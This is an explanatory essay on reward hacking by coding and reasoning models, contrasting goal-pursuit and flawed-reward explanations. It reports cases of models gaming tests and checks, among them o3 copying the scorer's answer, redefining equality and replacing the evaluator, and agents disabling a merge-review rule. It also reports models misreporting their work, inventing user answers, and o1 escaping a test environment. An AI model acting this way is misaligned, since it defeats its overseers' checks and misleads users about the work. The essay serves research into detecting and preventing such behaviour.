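# Reward hacking by reasoning and coding models: emergent goal pursuit or optimisation of a flawed reward?

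## Reward, graders and what counts as reward hacking

Reward hacking is scoring well on a measure in a way its designers did not intend. Researchers first catalogued it in game-playing programs and simulated robots. Since late 2024, many of the reports have concerned large language models, especially coding models and reasoning models, which write out their working (a chain of thought) before they answer or act. For example, a user asks a model to fix a program, and the model alters the tests or writes code that gives the right output only for the cases they cover. Some observers take this as a sign that the models have goals of their own, while others see it as the ordinary result of training any system on a badly chosen score.

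### How the training works

Developers first pretrain a language model by adjusting its parameters, the numbers that determine what it computes, until it predicts the next word well across an enormous body of text. That text includes code, machine learning textbooks and a good deal of fiction about AI, so a pretrained model can already write a program and explain what a reward is.

Reinforcement learning comes afterwards. The model makes attempts, a grader scores them, and each update strengthens the computations that led to high scores. *ReSyn* (2026), a paper on generating training tasks automatically, describes one round of this process. The trainer draws a question, and the model writes several candidate solutions, a₁ to a_G. A checking program V then gives each candidate a reward, rᵢ = V(aᵢ), which is 1 if the program judges the solution correct and 0 otherwise. A parameter update makes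 the rewarded solutions more likely and the others less likely. The loop does not record why a solution passed or what the developer wanted.

When an automatic check decides the reward in this way, the method is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the report on a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, attributes the model's results to hard questions, a reliable verifier and enough computing power, with no need for large-scale human annotation. During training, the model appeared to develop habits, such as checking its own work, that nobody had demonstrated. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), the first version went straight from pretraining to rewards for matching answers, running code successfully and keeping to a format. The full version added learned models of human preference only in its last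 stage.

A grader can also be a person or another model. In *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), a judge model marks each response against a rubric of weighted criteria, and the reward is the weighted total divided by the highest possible total. The training guide *What Broke & Why* (2026) recommends using programs as graders wherever the task allows. A program gives the same answer the same score every time and is unaffected by flattery, whereas a learned reward model is an approximation, and training can exploit its errors.

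### Why the grader is always a proxy

Suppose a developer wants a function that returns the number of days between two dates. No program can quickly confirm that a function is right for every pair of dates, so the developer writes five unit tests, small programs that each run the function on one input and compare the output with a known answer. Any function that passes all five earns the reward, but only some of the many functions that would pass actually count days. The reward depends only on those five outputs, while the developer cares about all dates and probably about whether a colleague can read the code.

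*Policy-Verified Self-Training* (2026) describes a verifiable reward as "exact with respect to its predicates, not to the author's intent." That paper trained software agents under written rules enforced by a program. In 71 training runs the agent completed its task while apparently breaking a rule, but in 26 of these the program had flagged a legitimate action. Verifiable rewards can therefore fail by rejecting legitimate actions as well as by accepting incorrect solutions. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) understates the problem when it calls accepting incorrect solutions their "only failure mode."

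The gap between what tests check and what people want isn't small, at least in software. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, had maintainers of open-source projects review AI-written code changes that had passed a standard benchmark's tests (*Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main*, 2026). According to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*, four maintainers reviewed 296 contributions and would have rejected about half of those that passed. These rejections aren't a count of cheating, since a change can pass the tests and still be clumsy or incomplete.

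Tests can also be too strict. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* describes tests in the original version of that benchmark so specific that they could reject correct fixes. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* explains that programmers write the tests in a code contribution to validate one particular change, so a different but equally good change may fail them. When no honest solution can pass the tests, a model can pass them only by cheating.

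There is also a mathematical reason to expect gaps between a proxy reward and the true one. The pair is hackable if some change in behaviour raises the expected proxy score while lowering the expected true score. *Defining and characterizing reward gaming* proves that when every possible policy (rule for choosing actions, including randomised ones) is available, any two rewards that rank behaviour differently are hackable unless one of them gives everything the same score. Useful unhackable pairs do exist when the choice is among a finite set of policies. The theorem shows that a harmful change in behaviour exists, but not whether a given training run will find it. Many runs evidently work with imperfect graders. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* found training robust to erroneous rewards, though it did not establish which errors produce which outcomes.

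The standard early example of a training run that did find the bad route comes from OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016). Jack Clark and Dario Amodei described a program they had trained on CoastRunners, a boat-racing game that awards points for hitting targets along the course but not directly for progress around it. They had assumed that the score would reflect the informal goal of finishing the race. Instead, the program found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a circle and repeatedly knock over three targets, timing each pass to the moment they reappeared. The boat caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, yet it scored on average 20 percent higher than human players. The points available in the lagoon explain this behaviour without assuming a hidden goal.

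### Four acts on one coding task

Language models have more ways to go wrong than the boat had, and the date function can keep them apart.

Specification gaming is finding an unintended solution that the stated measure accepts. For example, a developer might set a function-writing task as an exercise in calendar arithmetic, forbid the programming language's built-in date library, and grade the function with five tests that check only its outputs. A function that calls the library anyway would pass all five tests and also give correct answers for untested dates. It would still meet the two-part test in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026), which requires that developers or users did not intend the action and that it scores highly on the evaluation.

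Special-casing is a cruder form of specification gaming. The model writes code that handles only the known test inputs. For example, the function returns 31 for one pair of dates, 366 for another, and so on for all five pairs in the tests, but it doesn't work for any other pair.

In reward tampering, the model interferes with the scoring and leaves the function being tested unchanged. It might edit the test file so that every comparison succeeds, or write "5 passed" into the log from which the training program reads the result. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes tampering with the reward function, as in the first example, from tampering with its inputs, as in the second. *RH-Detect* (2026), a benchmark that pools eleven public datasets, uses the term more narrowly. It classes test modification with hard-coded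 answers as "evaluation gaming" and reserves "reward tampering" for changes to the code that computes the score, such as replacing a verify() function with one that always passes. This report counts both test modification and changes to the scoring code as tampering.

Reward-seeking may leave no trace in the code. A model might write correct calendar arithmetic, including leap years, because it expects a hidden test on 29 February. A model that only wanted the user to have a working function would have written the same lines. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, call a model reward-seeking to the extent that it has some representation of its grader and chooses its actions by what it thinks that grader will reward. The definition covers a model that values approval for its own sake and one that seeks approval to protect another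 objective, for instance by avoiding modification. It excludes the CoastRunners boat, which collected reward without any concept of a grader. Højmark and colleagues concede that the boundary is not sharp, because a model's awareness of its situation comes in degrees.

A model may write code that special-cases the tests merely because training has made that style of code more likely, without seeking reward. It can also seek reward while writing flawless code. Much of the dispute is about how far one can infer reward seeking from special-casing.

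The term "reward hacking" is confusing because it covers different kinds of behaviour. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) uses it for a cleaning robot that closes its eyes so that it sees no mess, a robot that pours bleach down the drain because its reward tracks the use of cleaning supplies, and a game-playing agent that tampers with the sensor counting its score. The bleach example illustrates Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. The sensor example is different because the agent replaces the measure.

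Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher who writes as TurnTrout, has complained that the 2016 definition combined two behaviours, finding unintended ways to produce high-scoring outputs and trying to increase the reward signal for its own sake. In 2022 Turner had argued that reinforcement learning would not produce systems that primarily value their reward signal. When language models began hard-coding test answers, many readers thought this refuted the argument. Turner drafted a partial concession before noticing that the 2022 essay was not about specification gaming.

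Other researchers deliberately keep the broad usage. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, treat tampering as part of the specification problem, because any real reward exists on a computer or in somebody's head, where an agent may be able to influence it. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) counts four mechanisms as "reward hacking", including neglect of unmeasured qualities. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues note that some authors reserve the term for what happens during training, while others apply it to any exploitation of an evaluation, including by a finished model. A report that "the model reward-hacked" may therefore refer to a low-effort function or an attack on the grading system, which are unlikely to support the same conclusion.

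### A sound reward and a wrong aim

In all these cases except reward-seeking, the measure or its implementation was flawed. A model can also learn the wrong thing from a reward without flaws.

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) describes an agent trained on CoinRun, a video game in which the player crosses a level full of obstacles to reach a coin. The agent earned 10 points for reaching the coin and nothing for anything else, which was what the designers wanted to reward. During training the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers placed it at random, the agent still dodged the obstacles skilfully, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. It had learned to go right, which had earned the same reward as getting the coin throughout training.

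Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation, meaning that the system keeps its abilities in a new setting but acts as though it were optimising a different reward from the one that trained it. A better scoring rule might have fixed the problem with the boat, but the CoinRun agent needed more varied training levels. Placing the coin at random in 2 percent of them greatly improved the agent's behaviour. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that scattering coins over the rightmost fifth of each level was enough for the agent to pursue them anywhere in a level.

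Saying that an agent has a "goal" here is only a claim about what best predicts its behaviour. The formal definition in Langosco and colleagues compares two probabilities for the agent's path through a level, one assuming that something is optimising a reward and the other assuming an arbitrary, unoptimised policy. If the path is more probable under the first assumption, and the agent still scores badly on the intended reward, the goal has misgeneralised. Even then, more than one goal can fit the behaviour. The agent might have been heading for the wall beside the coin, and it took further experiments to favour "move right".

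The same ambiguity can arise with the date function. Even if the developer's tests are perfect, "count the days correctly" and "make the tests pass" earn the same reward in training, so a model could learn either. The difference would appear only later, when a test is wrong and the model has to choose between them. A deployed model may therefore cheat because a flawed reward reinforced cheating, or because it learned the wrong objective from a sound reward, and the cheating alone is not enough to tell which.

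### Two pictures of AI

People interpret this evidence with different ideas of what an AI system is. Some see it as something like a new species or a new kind of mind, with aims that may differ from those of its makers. Langosco and colleagues warn that a capable system with the wrong goal may find power and deception useful for reaching it, and might stop people from switching it off. On this view, a model that rewrites its tests looks like an early example of such a system.

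The other picture treats AI as a technology like others. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, contrasted it with the first in an April 2025 essay that compared AI to electricity. In a passage quoted by Harvard's Berkman Klein Center (2025), they objected that utopian and dystopian visions both tend to treat AI as "akin to a separate species". In a later guide on their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, they explained that "normal" does not mean mundane or predictable, and that they want people to treat AI like other powerful general-purpose technologies. Their main argument is about how such technologies spread through society, and it does not depend on any theory of why a model edits a test file. But it makes it feel natural to explain such an edit as the result of an engineering fault, with a bad test suite seen as similar to a bad valve.

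There are two readings of reward hacking, such as when a language model cheats on its tests. The goal-pursuit reading holds that it shows models have acquired aims of their own, which they pursue flexibly. The optimisation reading holds that it is the expected result of training on a flawed reward, which makes cheating more likely, and that it can be explained without attributing aims to the model.

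## What models did to their tests, and what they knew

Supporters of the two readings disagree about what causes reward hacking, but they largely agree on what the models did. Much of the evidence comes from developers and outside evaluators, and some comes from ordinary coding sessions.

In early 2025, Anthropic published a system card (a document describing a model's tests and known faults) for its Claude 3.7 Sonnet model. Anthropic had noticed that the model occasionally special-cased tests when it worked as a coding agent, editing files and running programs over many steps. In some cases, it instead rewrote the failing test to match its code's output.

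The model typically added a special case late in a session, after it had tried several general solutions, run the tests, debugged and failed repeatedly. It often labelled the special case as one in a code comment. Conflicting tests and awkward edge cases made this behaviour more likely. Anthropic attributed it to reward hacking during reinforcement learning. User testing had missed it because it was rare in normal use, and a search of the model's reasoning on 9,833 varied prompts found no instances. Automated classifiers run on training transcripts detected it, and Anthropic reduced but did not eliminate it before release.

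### Three exploits by o3

METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (June 2025) describes more elaborate cheating. METR runs models on software and AI research tasks, which it had already tried on people and other models to make sure the instructions were clear and cheating was hard. Most of its examples come from OpenAI's reasoning model o3, though METR saw similar behaviour in OpenAI's earlier o1 and in Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

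In one task, o3 had to write a fast kernel, a small program that runs on a graphics processor. The scoring program computed the correct answer, ran o3's kernel, compared the two results and measured the time taken. o3's code searched the call stack, Python's record of the running functions and their data, found the answer the scorer had already computed, and returned it. It also disabled the command that makes the timer wait for the graphics processor to finish, so the kernel appeared to produce a correct result almost instantly. According to a note o3 left in the code, the program would fall back on a real kernel if it found no stored answer to copy.

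In a second case, the scorer checked whether o3's output was equal to the correct output. o3 returned an object with the right shape and type, but it redefined "equal" for that object so that every comparison came out true. The compute-heavy calculation never ran, and the recorded time was close to zero.

In a third task, which used programming-contest problems, o3 replaced the function that evaluates solutions with one that always reported success. The first replacement crashed because the scoring script required a different kind of function, so o3 diagnosed the error and wrote a second that worked. It could then submit the same trivial program for every problem, and the script printed an accuracy of 100 percent.

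Stopping the clock, redefining equality and replacing the evaluator are all reward tampering. To write each exploit, o3 had to read or infer how the scorer worked, and it had to debug the evaluator replacement before it would run. By contrast, the CoastRunners boat could find its lagoon by trial and error.

### How often it happened

In METR's tests, o3's rate of reward hacking varied greatly by task. On HCAST, a large suite of software tasks, o3 reward-hacked in 0.7 percent of runs. On RE-Bench, a smaller set of AI research problems, the rate was more than 43 times higher, or roughly 30 percent. On one RE-Bench task, o3 eventually reward-hacked in every run METR generated. These figures are for an earlier version of o3, but METR saw similar results with the released version.

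METR offered several possible explanations for the gap between the suites. On RE-Bench the model could read the entire scoring function, which made the function easier to bypass and may also have drawn the model's attention to bypassing it. The RE-Bench tasks may also have been harder, and METR had connected the model to them through different software. The comparison can't separate these explanations, so neither 0.7 percent nor 30 percent is a reliable measure of o3's general tendency to cheat.

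Cheating was also difficult to count. For RE-Bench, METR looked for suspiciously high scores, and where it confirmed cheating, it read every run on that group of tasks. This turned up far more examples, because many attempts at cheating had failed and so hadn't produced high scores. That method doesn't work for HCAST, where many tasks are scored only as pass or fail, so METR had Claude 3.7 Sonnet read the transcripts and flag suspicious ones for people to review. When METR tried both methods on the same runs from an older Claude model, both found the same two cases of cheating, the model-based monitor alone found two more, and the high-score method alone found one. METR concluded that its totals might be significant underestimates.

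Some cases were borderline. METR left one task out of its results because models kept using forbidden operations and it was unclear whether they were exploiting a weak check or had forgotten the rule. On the programming-contest task, o3 often wrote code to read an answer file that did not exist. METR counted these attempts as reward hacking because training might have instilled the habit, but conceded that looking for absent answers isn't clearly cheating.

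METR qualified its use of the term "reward hacking" because the models received no reward for their scores on these evaluations. Their training was finished, so a high score didn't change them. METR's explanation was that o3 had learned to cheat in training, where cheating was rewarded, and that the habit carried over to tasks that looked similar.

### Whether o3 could tell that it was cheating

Language models, unlike the CoastRunners program, can describe a user's intentions in some detail. METR tested whether o3 could do so in cases where it had cheated.

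After o3 produced a plan to exploit the scoring of one task, METR asked it ten times whether the plan adhered to the user's intention, and o3 answered "no" every time. But on some other tasks, o3 reliably answered that its exploit was what the user wanted. METR suggested that a model might treat certain tasks, especially cybersecurity tasks, which already call for hacking, as a game in which finding an unconventional solution is part of the challenge.

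The ten answers show that o3 could classify the plan correctly when asked, but not that it had made the same judgement while writing the plan. A pilot project between METR and OpenAI provided some evidence about o3's reasoning at that earlier stage. METR built a classifier to detect reasoning about reward hacking, and OpenAI ran it over the hidden chains of thought from 2,752 of METR's past queries to o3. OpenAI then sent METR the 15 highest-scoring examples and 10 chosen at random from the rest. In the flagged examples, METR found that o3 reasoned about the exploit in much the same terms as in its visible output, though tersely and often in incomplete sentences. o3 was therefore considering the exploit as a strategy before it acted, whatever it thought the user wanted.

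In its second test, METR told the model what the user wanted. It added one of four instructions to the prompt for a single task, which involved speeding up a program for training language models. It ran each version 20 times and recorded how often o3's first response contained a plan to reward-hack. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a review for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, reproduces the results.

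| Instruction added to the task | Runs with a plan to reward-hack |
|---|---|
| None | 80% (16 of 20) |
| Use only methods that the task's designer likely intended | 95% (19 of 20) |
| "Please do not cheat." | 80% (16 of 20) |
| "Please do not reward hack." | 70% (14 of 20) |
| The code will help researchers working on Alzheimer's disease, so take no shortcuts | 70% (14 of 20) |

Each row has only 20 runs, so the differences between rows mean little. With an observed rate of 70 percent, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 46 to 88 percent, so the table doesn't show that mentioning the designer's intentions made things worse or that the Alzheimer's story helped. It does rule out a large effect, since none of these instructions came close to stopping the behaviour.

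METR cautioned that its figures may be too low. OpenAI's systems sometimes blocked a prompt as a breach of OpenAI's usage policy, and METR re-ran those prompts, which would undercount cheating if blocking was more common when o3 was cheating. METR also thought the Alzheimer's story was somewhat contrived and expected o3 to notice, so o3 might behave differently if it believed that something important depended on its work.

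People who attempted the same tasks also had a reason to cheat, because METR pays them more for better scores, but METR knew of only one who had done the kind of thing the models did. The comparison is imperfect because people had easier ways to cheat, such as starting their clock late, which METR occasionally caught someone doing. METR allowed that people might have behaved more like the models if they had been limited to the clever methods.

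METR wrote that the models "seem misaligned with the user's goals". In the same post, it called the behaviour unsurprising in one sense, since reinforcement learning strengthens whatever earns reward. Advocates of either reading can therefore quote the post. METR also judged the cheating it had seen relatively harmless, because o3 described its methods openly and the resulting programs usually failed in obvious ways.

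### Tests that contradict the task

METR had to decide by hand whether each suspicious run was a cheat. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) avoids most of that work by setting tasks that no honest solution can pass.

The researchers started with SWE-bench, a benchmark of real bugs from open-source projects, and LiveCodeBench, a benchmark of self-contained programming puzzles. For each task, they had a language model alter the tests to contradict the written description. In the "one-off" version, the model changed a single expected value, so a function whose correct output is 2 might have to return 3 to pass. In the "conflicting" version, the model kept the original test and added a contradictory copy, so the same function had to return both 2 and 3 for the same input. The researchers checked the altered SWE-bench tasks by running the known correct fix and an empty fix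 that changed nothing, and discarded any task that either one passed. That left 349 SWE-bench tasks and 103 puzzles, each in both versions.

The model had instructions to give the description priority, to stop and explain if it found a flawed test, and not to modify the tests. But it could read and edit the test files, and it had up to ten submissions, seeing the failures after each. A pass almost always means that the model broke its instructions, so the pass rate serves as a cheating rate.

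GPT-5, the strongest model in the study, cheated on 76 percent of the one-off SWE-bench tasks and 54 percent of the conflicting ones, but on only 2.9 percent of the one-off puzzles. The other models also cheated more on SWE-bench than on the puzzles. Within SWE-bench, Zhong and colleagues found that the easier the original task was, the more often models cheated on its impossible version. They suggested that on a difficult task, even a shortcut requires the model to understand a lot of code.

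The models did more than edit the tests. One test required a single value to equal two different pieces of text, so GPT-5 created a type of object that counts as equal to any text. Another test expected different outputs for identical inputs, so Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote code that recognised the test's exact settings, counted how many times the test had called it and gave a different answer on the second call. OpenAI's models used a mixture of such tricks, whereas the Claude models and Qwen3-Coder mostly rewrote the tests, which the instructions expressly forbade.

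Models sometimes gave reasons for code that cheated. One task asked Claude Opus 4.1 to make a database tool use new setting names in place of outdated ones, but the altered test required the outdated name's value to take precedence when both were present. Claude wrote code that gave the outdated name priority and said this was for backward compatibility. Another model, which was checking for cheating, accepted the explanation. Zhong and colleagues could not tell whether Claude had made up a pretext or misunderstood the task. Such cases help explain why their monitors caught 86 to 89 percent of the cheats on the puzzles but only 42 to 65 percent on SWE-bench.

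The rates also depended heavily on the setting. When the researchers hid the tests, cheating on SWE-bench fell almost to zero, but the models also did worse on the original, solvable tasks. Making the tests read-only preserved performance on those tasks and prevented the crudest cheat, editing the tests. Models could still write code that special-cased the test inputs or redefined equality so that comparisons passed.

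Some models cheated much less when they could ask for human help. In the main experiment, the instructions told the model to stop if a test was flawed, but the surrounding program kept returning failure reports and prompting another attempt. Zhong and colleagues also tried a version in which the model could end the session by submitting a set phrase that called for human help. On the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, GPT-5's cheating rate dropped from 54 to 9 percent and o3's from 49 to 12 percent. Claude Opus 4.1's rate changed much less. The two OpenAI models' higher rates therefore come from a setting where the only alternative to cheating was to keep failing. A model that edits the tests in that setting has still disobeyed its instructions, but it evidently had no strong preference for cheating over asking for help.

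### Telling models not to cheat

METR found that instructions barely affected o3, but Zhong and colleagues found that they could greatly reduce cheating. On the conflicting puzzles, GPT-5 cheated in 92 percent of cases when the prompt only asked it to implement the function, pass all the tests and leave them unmodified. The strictest prompt, which told it to stop and explain any flawed test, reduced the rate to 1 percent. The same change reduced o3's rate from above 85 percent to 33 percent.

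The wording of the prompts probably explains some of the difference between the studies. "Please do not cheat" leaves the model to decide what counts as cheating and what to do if it can't succeed honestly. The strict prompt in *ImpossibleBench* described the problem the model would face and specified how to respond. The type of task also mattered. On the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, which use realistic software, a looser prompt raised GPT-5's cheating rate only from 54 to 66 percent and Claude Opus 4.1's from 50 to 55 percent, so both models still cheated often under the strict prompt.

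A larger and more recent experiment falls between these results. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 models on 23 hacking exercises under three prompts and audited each of the 1,518 runs. With the ordinary prompt, 37.1 percent of the successful runs involved cheating, such as looking up a published solution or reading the answer from the evaluation's files. The models passed 41.5 percent of the exercises on average, but solved only 26.1 percent honestly.

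A second prompt told the models to solve each exercise legitimately and not to search the internet for the answer, and a third listed prohibited behaviours and warned that cheating meant automatic failure. The tendency to cheat fell from 33.0 percent under the ordinary prompt to 8.5 percent under the harshest. Eight models still obtained some passes by cheating, and four models cheated more under a stricter prompt. The remaining cheats also shifted from web searches towards probing the systems that ran the test. The reduction of about three quarters is substantial, although Kouremetis presents the outcome as a failure of prompting. These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that models never respond to such instructions, or that they cheat only because nobody told them not to.

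### Five models on hacking tasks

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, published *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, a count of cheating that covers three OpenAI models and two from Anthropic. The tasks told each model to find a "flag", a hidden string of letters and numbers, by breaking into a simulated computer system. Each task had a defined scope and a set of rules. AISI counted an action as cheating if it went outside the scope or broke a rule to reach the goal by a shortcut, but stressed that the label did not necessarily imply an intention to deceive.

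All five models tried to cheat in some runs. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports rates from AISI's charts, from 7.8 percent of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1 percent (67 of 475) for GPT-5.4. Models searched the internet for solutions, attacked machines that were not their target and probed the evaluation software to see if it would leak the flag. An automated monitor counted the attempts, including failed ones, and AISI treats the figures as lower bounds because the monitor may have missed cases. People also review the transcripts behind AISI's published capability results, and as far as AISI knows, undetected cheating has not inflated those results.

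In the most extreme case, AISI had accidentally misconfigured a task so that nobody could solve it. The model kept trying, and eventually it wrote and ran code on an outside service on the open internet to try to get into AISI's evaluation infrastructure. The attempt set off a security alert and did no damage, but AISI acknowledged that it could have succeeded against a less secure system.

AISI also asked the models afterwards whether they had done anything prohibited or suspicious. The models did not consistently acknowledge what they had done, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Often a model reported the action accurately but called it allowed, which AISI thought might sometimes reflect a genuine misunderstanding of the rules. That is possible on a task that consists of breaking into computers, and it fits METR's earlier suggestion about cybersecurity tasks. Press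 coverage made the result sound more like wholesale denial. Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, wrote that most of the models would not admit that they had done anything wrong.

The models' written reasoning did not settle what they knew either. AISI found cases in which a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then went ahead, which is stronger evidence of awareness than the model's answer when questioned afterwards. But according to The Decoder, Claude Opus 4.7 produced no reasoning for 87 percent of its cheating actions, because the model determines when to write out its reasoning. GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning contained no sign of anything unauthorised in 40 percent of cases.

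A model's reasoning can show that it recognised a cheat, but a model may also recognise one without mentioning it. Anthropic had demonstrated this with Claude 3.7 Sonnet by adding hints to multiple-choice questions and selecting the cases where a hint changed the model's answer. One type of hint was a snippet of grading code that revealed the correct option. The model's reasoning never mentioned this code as the cause of the answers it had evidently changed. Averaged over six types of hint, the model acknowledged the hint 30 percent of the time on one set of questions and 19 percent on a harder set.

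### Ordinary coding sessions

All of these results come from evaluations, and several involve tasks that were accidentally or deliberately broken. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (August 2026), by Transluce, a research organisation that studies AI behaviour, instead examined about 8,600 sessions in which people used coding agents for their own work. More than half of the sessions came from SWE-chat, a public collection, and the rest came from Transluce.

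Transluce looked for two behaviours related to test tampering, but did not count test tampering itself. "Overselling" means giving the user a materially better picture of the work than the evidence in the session supports, for example by reporting that tests pass when the agent never ran them. "Monitor evasion" means weakening a check on the agent's work without permission. A language model graded every session against a detailed rubric, and whenever it rated an instance severe, a second model generated the opposing argument. Severe instances had to be flagrant or have serious consequences, such as putting unreviewed code into live use.

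The judge found overselling in 34.7 percent of the public sessions and monitor evasion in 14.7 percent. Severe cases were much rarer, at 1.8 percent for overselling and 1.9 percent for monitor evasion. In Transluce's own sessions, the overall rates were 5.7 and 0.7 percent, and there were almost no severe cases.

The broad figures include some very minor offences. In one example, the agent had added a link to a web page and listed it under "Verified working", although it could not see the page without logging in. In one severe case, a project's settings required a reviewer's approval before changes could be merged. The agent switched off the requirement, merged its code, which then went live automatically, and switched the requirement back on. In another, a broken tool for asking the user questions returned sixteen empty replies. The agent recorded a decision by the user for each one and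 saved these decisions in a file that other agents would treat as settled. When the user asked where the answers had come from, the agent replied that it had been making them up.

Transluce found that agents often described skipping a check as "pragmatic" or "expedient", particularly when they judged the change to be small. One agent considered fixing type errors in a set of test files, but instead added a line to each file that turned the type checker off, saying this was faster. These agents had no benchmark score to raise, but they had checks to get past and a user waiting for the work, so their situation still resembled their training.

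The 2 percent figures need some care. One user accounted for 41 of the severe cases of monitor evasion, almost half, possibly because that user's projects contained explicit review rules to break. Evasion can't occur in a session without a review process. Most of the public sessions also involved a single model, Claude Opus 4.6, so the rates are weak evidence about coding agents in general. It was also sometimes unclear whether the user minded. In one session the agent repeatedly overrode the protection on the main copy of the code, and the user just asked it to commit more changes.

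## The case that the behaviour is goal pursuit

Some of the people who see goal pursuit in these cases had a theory before they had the examples. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) were writing about the aims of advanced AI long before language models could code. Their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is named for its conclusion about machines that outdo people at every mental task. In an earlier step that bears on edited test files, they argue that training a system to succeed at hard tasks produces something that steers towards outcomes, and that these may not be the outcomes its makers had in mind.

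### What the theory predicted

Yudkowsky and Soares call this steering "wanting". In *Resources for Chapter 3*, on the book's website, they say an AI wants something if it reliably steers the world towards certain sorts of outcome, anticipating obstacles and adapting as circumstances change. They define wanting by behaviour and leave open whether the AI has feelings.

Soares laid out the reasoning to the political scientist Yascha Mounk in the podcast interview *Nate Soares on Why AI Could Kill Us All*. A developer who wants an AI to cure cancer can't train it on a million earlier cures, so training has to instil general skills such as persistence, gathering resources and getting around obstacles. Soares uses chess as an analogy. A chess program that wins will mostly be one that defends its queen, even if it doesn't care about the queen. Likewise, an AI that finishes long and difficult projects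 will behave as though it were driven, because one that gave up at each obstacle would not finish. Many people imagine that future systems will stop falling apart on long projects but stay as obedient as today's, which Soares compares to wanting a chess program that wins its games but still throws away its queen.

Soares makes a separate argument about which goals a system pursues, rather than how hard it pursues them, using a comparison with evolution. Natural selection "trained" humans to pass on their genes, and it produced people who eat ice cream and use contraception. Sugar and fat were once linked to health, and health to having children, so people acquired a taste for sugar and fat. Soares expects what AIs want to be just as loosely related to their training. A coding model that steers towards passing tests when its developer wanted working software would be a mild case.

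Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, expressed a similar view in an October 2025 speech, *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear*. He called AI "a real and mysterious creature, not a simple and predictable machine" and said that as these systems get smarter, they develop more complicated goals. Clark had co-written the 2016 post about the CoastRunners boat, and he said in the speech that the boat was willing to keep setting itself on fire as long as it obtained its goal, the high score. He said a language model optimising some confusing reward for helpfulness was no different.

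The boat is an awkward example for the goal-pursuit reading because it had no concept of a race or a designer, and the 2016 post attributed its behaviour to a faulty reward. If language models are no different, calling the score a model's "goal" adds little to saying that training raised the score. Clark may not have needed to distinguish having a goal from being trained to score highly. In the discussion after the speech, Clark said it made no difference whether the systems were truly self-aware or were playing at being a person, since nobody could fully explain or predict them either way. Other supporters of the reading rely on the ways language models differ from the boat.

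In *The Hugging Face Incident*, posted on his blog Astral Codex Ten in July 2026 after OpenAI models broke into another company's servers during a hacking test, Scott Alexander argues that training models on complex tasks gives them goals based on success. Sceptics used to object that language models have no goals because they only predict the next word, which in practice means imitating people. Drawing on the forecast *AI 2027*, Alexander replies that this was a temporary reprieve, because companies wanted models that could carry out complex tasks and so added training on coding, hacking and games. He says this training makes a model "want" to succeed at the task in front of it, repeat the sorts of action that worked before, and gain abilities that make it more successful in general.

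### From a cheat to a goal

With the theory in the background, the argument from the cheating itself has five steps:

1. The model knows what the user meant.
2. It does something else.
3. It varies its means.
4. It keeps going when something blocks it.
5. A goal is the best short explanation of all this.

Soares cites user reports of coding models that changed the tests. When a user told the model to stop and solve the actual problem, it would admit its mistake and then change the tests again, this time hiding the change. Soares concludes that the model "in some sense knows" what its users want and does something else anyway. METR's questioning of o3 supports this for some tasks, though on others o3 maintained that its exploit was what the user wanted.

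Recent models hack rewards more flexibly than older systems did. According to *Reward hacking is becoming more sophisticated and deliberate in frontier LLMs*, earlier systems usually found exploits by accident while trying random actions, whereas recent models often reason about how they are being evaluated and act on that reasoning. In one of its examples, the research group Palisade asked models to beat a powerful chess program, and OpenAI's o1-preview and DeepSeek-R1 sometimes replaced their opponent with a dummy version or overwrote the board with a winning position. In the MIRI review, Rogero writes that much of the reward hacking of 2026 "looks deliberate and premeditated". When agents can't find leaked answers on the web, they may look for the test's source code on the code-hosting site GitHub. If developers restrict access to GitHub, the agents look for commands that get around the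 restriction or for copies on other sites.

Soares's main example of persistence dates from autumn 2024, when OpenAI tested o1's hacking skills by having it steal secret files from several servers. The testers had accidentally failed to start one server, so nobody could have stolen its file in the intended way. According to Soares, o1 found a way out of the test environment and started the server. It also added a command that made the server return the file, so it didn't need to break in.

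The assumption that the model is trying to get a passing result explains all of these acts, and it predicts that a model with one exploit closed off will look for another. Each act could instead be explained by a separate habit, such as editing tests or scanning networks, but this would require adding a habit for every new exploit and wouldn't help predict the next one. Similarly, people can't foresee a strong chess program's moves, but they can foresee the result by assuming that it is trying to win.

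### What would count as a goal

One can attribute almost any behaviour to some goal after the fact. Saying that a model edits its tests because its goal is to edit tests, for example, explains nothing. The claim that reward hacking is goal pursuit is testable only if someone specifies the goal as an outcome in advance and can use it to predict what the model will do when the usual route to that outcome changes.

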